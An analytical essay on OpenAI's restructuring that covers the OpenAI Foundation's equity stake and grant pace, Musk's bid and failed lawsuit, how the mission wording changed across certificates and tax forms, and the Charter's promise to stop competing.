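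A tax filing obtained by The New York Times gave the first public value for the warrant. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides that total into $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to shares, as of 31 December 2025. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) identifies those rights as warrants, so the warrant was worth almost a fifth as much as the shares. It also reports that the Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation. Outsiders still can't check the estimate of the warrant's value without the number of shares or the assumptions behind it.

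The Foundation's stake has probably fallen since, perhaps to 22.3% after the funding round of March 2026. This doesn't necessarily make the Foundation poorer, because when a company sells new shares at a fair price, existing owners hold a smaller part of a company that has more money. The Foundation's 22.3% is worth as much as its 26% was if the company's value has risen by about 17%.

Almost all of this wealth is on paper. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025, according to Quartz, so the Foundation can hardly count on dividends. To spend on a large scale, it will probably have to sell shares or borrow against them.

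In October 2025 Taylor announced a $25 billion commitment to health and curing diseases, and to "AI resilience," meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks and help society withstand them. He gave no date for spending the money. In March 2026 he wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. Only part of this counts toward the $25 billion, because it also covers work on jobs and community programs.

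The nonprofit's grants have grown quickly from a very low base. It gave away $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, and about $41 million in 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 money went out in December, when the Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community organizations, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. It gave another $50 million to 163 nonprofits in October 2026. By December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, IT之家 reports.

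The Foundation's approvals are ahead of the schedule Taylor set in March, but they are still small compared with its assets. $1 billion is 0.6% of $167 billion, and at $1 billion every eight months, the Foundation would take almost 17 years to reach the $25 billion, even if every grant counted toward it. The Foundation has only just hired its program heads and is probably right not to rush, but it will have to move much faster for its wealth to matter much to the public.

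The Foundation's choice of grants could also favor the company. Not For Private Gain worried that the Foundation might avoid funding safety research that exposes risks in OpenAI's models, or might pay for job training that mostly teaches people to use ChatGPT. The worry about job training looks less serious so far, since the community grants are unrestricted and OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) promises that recipients can use any AI tools or none. The worry about safety research is harder to dismiss, because the Foundation put Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, in charge of the AI resilience program, which is supposed to fund independent testing of models.

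### Musk's bid and lawsuit

Musk objected to much more than the price. He had given the nonprofit roughly $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. His claim of breach of charitable trust was that he had donated specifically for the development of AI for the public's benefit, and that OpenAI had used his money to build a business for private gain. His claim of unjust enrichment was that it would be unfair to let the defendants keep what they had gained from his donations.

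While Musk was suing over the nonprofit's assets, a group of investors he led offered $97.4 billion for them on 10 February 2025. The board rejected the offer within days, but the size of the bid was awkward. It was more than three times the roughly $30 billion that, according to recent press reports, the nonprofit would get for giving up control and its claim on future profits.

Musk was not a neutral judge of the price, because he owned a competing AI company, xAI, and had an obvious interest in disrupting OpenAI's plans. OpenAI called the bid a sham. The stake the Foundation received in October, worth $130 billion, was larger than his offer, and the Foundation also kept control, but OpenAI's value had risen in the meantime. At the $300 billion valuation that Fortune gave in May, the offer from Musk's group was equivalent to about 32% of the company, compared with the 26% the Foundation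 received. Part of the difference would have been a payment for control.

The bid may also have influenced the structure that OpenAI adopted. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from that February that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unsolicited takeover. If so, OpenAI gave the Foundation the power to appoint the company's directors partly to keep Musk out, as well as in response to pressure from the attorneys general.

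OpenAI's main answer to the lawsuit was that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit in 2017, under his control. This seriously weakens any claim that he donated on the understanding that OpenAI would never have a commercial arm. It doesn't settle whether the charity was later free to remove the limits on investors' returns, because any misuse of charitable assets would harm the public regardless of what Musk wanted in 2017.

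The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury, whose verdict does not bind the judge, found that Musk had brought his claims too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed. OpenAI had publicly announced its for-profit company in 2019, five years before he sued. On appeal, Musk would have to overturn the finding on timing before any court could consider the charitable trust question. The attorneys general were not parties to the lawsuit, so its outcome does not stop them from bringing their own case.

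## How the wording of the mission changed

Any charitable trust case an attorney general brought against OpenAI would depend on the charity's purpose. OpenAI has stated its mission in certificates of incorporation, the Charter, its yearly tax returns and its blog posts, and these statements differ in wording and legal force.

### Which wordings bind OpenAI

The certificates of incorporation matter most, because a charity's directors owe their duty to the purpose stated in its certificate. The October 2025 terms require OpenAI Group's certificate to contain the same mission as the Foundation's, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. *Our structure* says that the two bodies "have the same mission," but only the Foundation's directors must always put it first.

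OpenAI had planned to give the PBC this mission from the start. Its December 2024 post described a PBC with "the OpenAI mission as its public benefit interest," so Not For Private Gain was mistaken when it wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had not committed to this in its original proposal. The post only stated a plan, though, and the attorneys general made it a condition.

The Foundation's own mission is less firmly fixed. In its agreement with the California Department of Justice, OpenAI promised only that this mission would stay the same "as of the Recapitalization," and the 21 days' notice it must give California covers changes to the company's mission, not the Foundation's. The Foundation would probably have to give notice anyway, because OpenAI also promised that the two missions would be identical, and it would be hard to change one without the other.

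The Charter has no legal force of its own, but contracts used to give it some. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), an agreement with investors, opens with a warning that the duty to the mission and the Charter's principles comes before any obligation to make a profit.

A charity briefly describes its mission or most significant activities on its tax return, Form 990. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) says the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can use this description to judge whether the charity is keeping to its mission and deserves its tax exemption. But a charity doesn't change its legal purpose by describing it differently on the form.

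Blog posts are the least binding of OpenAI's statements, but they can still get the company into legal trouble if they mislead people. Bonta's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack includes a claim about deceptive safety statements.

### Ten years of versions

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it sent to California's registry of charities, includes the nonprofit's original certificate from December 2015. Under the certificate, the nonprofit's specific purpose was to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence." The technology would benefit the public, and OpenAI would seek to open source it "when applicable." The certificate mentions neither AGI nor safety, although OpenAI wrote on the registration form that it wanted to help the world build safe AI.

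The current mission appeared in the 2018 Charter and entered the nonprofit's certificate on 23 April 2020. Not for Private Gain quoted it from the amended certificate in the April 2025 open letter, and the quoted sentence doesn't mention safety either. The tax forms kept older language for several more years:

| Date | Document | Main aim | Wording on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Nonprofit's certificate | Technology that "will benefit the public" | None |
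| 2016–2017 | Form 990 | "advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity" | "help the world build safe AI technology" |
| 2018 | Charter | Ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | "safe and beneficial AGI" |
| 2018–2019 | Form 990 | As in 2016, without a sentence about openly sharing plans | As in 2016 |
| April 2020 | Nonprofit's amended certificate | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None in the sentence quoted |
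| 2020 | Form 990 | As in 2018, but "humanity" replaces "humanity as a whole" | As in 2016 |
| 2021 | Form 990 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022–2023 | Form 990 | As in 2021, but AI that "safely benefits humanity" | "safely," plus the 2021 wording |
| October 2025 | OpenAI Group's certificate | Same as the nonprofit's certificate | None in the mission, but a separate clause on safety decisions |
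| 2024 (filed in late 2025) | Form 990 | Same as the nonprofit's certificate | None |

OpenAI often describes its mission as if it had never changed. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the founders adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but the founding certificate has no such sentence. OpenAI was more candid in its December 2024 post, which quoted the founding goal, said that OpenAI had "rephrased" the mission in 2019 (the new wording was already in the 2018 Charter), and argued that the new words served "the same goal—benefiting humanity."

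OpenAI is right in that general sense, but almost any change to a charity's purpose would pass the same test, including dropping its commitment to share its plans openly.

### The missing word "safely"

Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies how nonprofits are held to account, pointed out in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* that "safely" had disappeared from the mission statement in OpenAI's filing for 2024. He took this as a sign that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that every previous filing had contained the word and that OpenAI removed it when it restructured.

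The second claim is wrong, as Gioino's own list of the filings shows. "Safely" appears only in the forms for 2022 and 2023, but all the earlier forms mention "safe AI technology," so the 2024 form was the first to leave out safety altogether.

The connection to the restructuring is also weaker than it looks. The short mission had been in the nonprofit's certificate for more than five years when OpenAI restructured, and OpenAI's critics were quoting it six months before the deal closed. When OpenAI rewrote the form, it copied its existing legal purpose rather than changing it. The restructuring may still have influenced the timing. OpenAI's lawyers presumably wanted its documents to match while two attorneys general were reading them, and the old description had become awkward for an organisation raising tens of billions of dollars from investors.

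OpenAI also deleted a phrase from the form that deserves more attention than "safely." Until 2023, OpenAI told the IRS that it pursued its mission "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return," which matched the warning in that year's investors' agreement. The form describes the charity, whose duty hasn't changed, but since the restructuring the old phrase would mislead readers about the business the charity controls.

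The investors' agreement is also better evidence than the tax form that OpenAI dropped safety from a binding text. In the agreement, the mission was to ensure that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity." The mission in OpenAI Group's certificate omits "safe," but the certificate includes the clause requiring directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The company's directors are about as tightly bound as before on those issues, but less tightly bound on everything else. Putting "safe" back into the mission would not fix the looser obligations on those other issues.

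Ebrahim listed this clause among the conditions meant to promote safety. He still thought the boards would be hard to hold accountable, because neither organisation's mission refers to safety.

He has a point, because the clause refers directors to the mission, which doesn't specify how much risk to accept. Suppose OpenAI has a model that could speed up medical research but also carries a small chance of helping someone make a biological weapon. Two directors could sincerely disagree about whether releasing it would benefit humanity, and neither would be breaking the clause.

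However, the word "safely" wouldn't settle that disagreement either, since the directors would then argue about what counts as safe. The duty is also clearer than Ebrahim suggests. An AGI that caused a catastrophe would plainly not benefit all of humanity, and a court might look at what OpenAI has said about the mission elsewhere. According to the cases cited in the April 2025 open letter, Delaware courts consider such outside evidence if a certificate is ambiguous, and California courts consider it if it supports a meaning the words can reasonably bear. An attorney general could cite the Charter, the investors' agreement and Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress, in which he described the mission as "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial." That argument would be decent, but much less certain than one based on a rule in the certificate.

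Defining the mission's terms would have been more useful than restoring one adverb. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* proposed that OpenAI use the PBC's certificate to explain in more detail what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. Because certificates are public, outsiders could then have compared OpenAI's decisions with its definitions. The attorneys general settled for the same short mission in both certificates.

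Ebrahim also blamed them for letting OpenAI abandon its mission of safety. This seems unfair as far as the wording goes, because they kept the charity's existing purpose and obtained a safety clause for the company's certificate.

### What counts as fulfilling the mission

OpenAI changed the meaning of its mission more through its blog posts than through any edit to its tax form. In December 2024 it described the mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system." It also wrote that it began delivering the benefits part of its mission when it launched its first product, instead of waiting for AGI.

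In a letter published in the May 2025 post, Altman called ChatGPT one of the "most direct fulfillments of our mission" he could imagine. He wrote that the best way to fulfill the mission was to make OpenAI's services available to everyone, which would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps trillions. He acknowledged that this was a change, writing that many people around OpenAI in its early days thought only a few trusted people should have AI.

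This argument has some merit. Hundreds of millions of people already used ChatGPT, most of them for free, and the Charter had predicted that AI would affect society broadly before AGI arrived. It would be strange for a charity with this mission to ignore those effects.

If every new user counts as progress toward the mission, the board has little reason to turn down growth. On Altman's reading, making money and benefiting humanity would rarely conflict, and the company could cite its sales as evidence that it was keeping its promise to the public.

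OpenAI sometimes leaves AGI out when stating its mission. Not For Private Gain quotes a March 2025 policy submission in which OpenAI described its mission as ensuring that "as AI advances, it benefits everyone." The group objected that this wording could suggest OpenAI advances its mission mainly by making useful tools, which any AI company could say of itself.

The critics read the mission more literally, as making AGI go well, whoever builds it. They rely on Brockman's 2019 explanation and on the Charter, in which OpenAI promises to "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others to achieve this outcome." In one passage of their May 2025 letter to California, OpenAI's lawyers instead stated the mission as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity."

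Critics say OpenAI's mission is to "ensure" that AGI benefits everyone, while its lawyers say it is to "develop" AGI that does. If a rival built a safe AGI with OpenAI's help and everyone benefited, OpenAI would have achieved its mission only on the critics' reading. The critics have the stronger argument because the certificate and the Charter both use "ensure."

### The promise to stop competing

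One promise in the Charter makes sense only on the critics' reading. OpenAI wrote that it feared a race to AGI without time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

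Suppose OpenAI's leaders thought that a careful rival had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and that OpenAI was a year behind it. OpenAI's promise would then require it to stop racing and offer help, perhaps by lending the rival staff or computing power. But OpenAI itself judges how close the rival is, whether the rival's values are acceptable and whether OpenAI is behind, so it would never have to keep the promise if it always believed it was ahead.

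The promise also assumes that one project will pull ahead. The Charter gives no guidance on what to do if four companies are equally close, though by May 2025 Altman no longer expected a single dominant project. The open letter had asked whether OpenAI considered the other leading AI companies unaligned with its mission, and that question has become more pressing. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, some of OpenAI's rivals are probably within two years of AGI too.

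For most of 2025 it was unclear whether the PBC would keep the Charter. In October the attorneys general made keeping it a condition, which a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called "one of the key concessions that we got." The concession is fairly modest. The company must publish the Charter, which the California agreement describes as the principles the company "will use" to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the Charter's promise to stop competing would legally bind the company only if it were in the company's certificate, which it isn't.

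The California agreement doesn't reproduce the Charter's text or list it among the documents that the company needs the Foundation's approval to change. Bonta could still argue that "will use" is itself a commitment, since he relied on it when he accepted the restructuring.

The safety clause in the company's certificate may be more useful. OpenAI made the promise because it feared a race would leave too little time for safety, so a decision to keep racing is arguably a safety issue. If so, the directors would have to ignore what stopping would cost shareholders, and the Charter would be the obvious guide to what the mission required.

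OpenAI's promise to stop competing was still in the Charter on its website in September 2026, though *Not For Private Gain* found little public indication of how OpenAI regarded it. Doubts about the promise come mostly from a newer document, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists five principles that guide OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It repeats the mission but leaves out the promise.

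Altman didn't write that the new principles replaced the Charter, so Desmarais (2026) goes too far in reporting, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. Altman also wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This covers some situations that the Charter doesn't, such as a joint pause when no company is clearly ahead. But Altman only predicted this cooperation, while the Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safer project.
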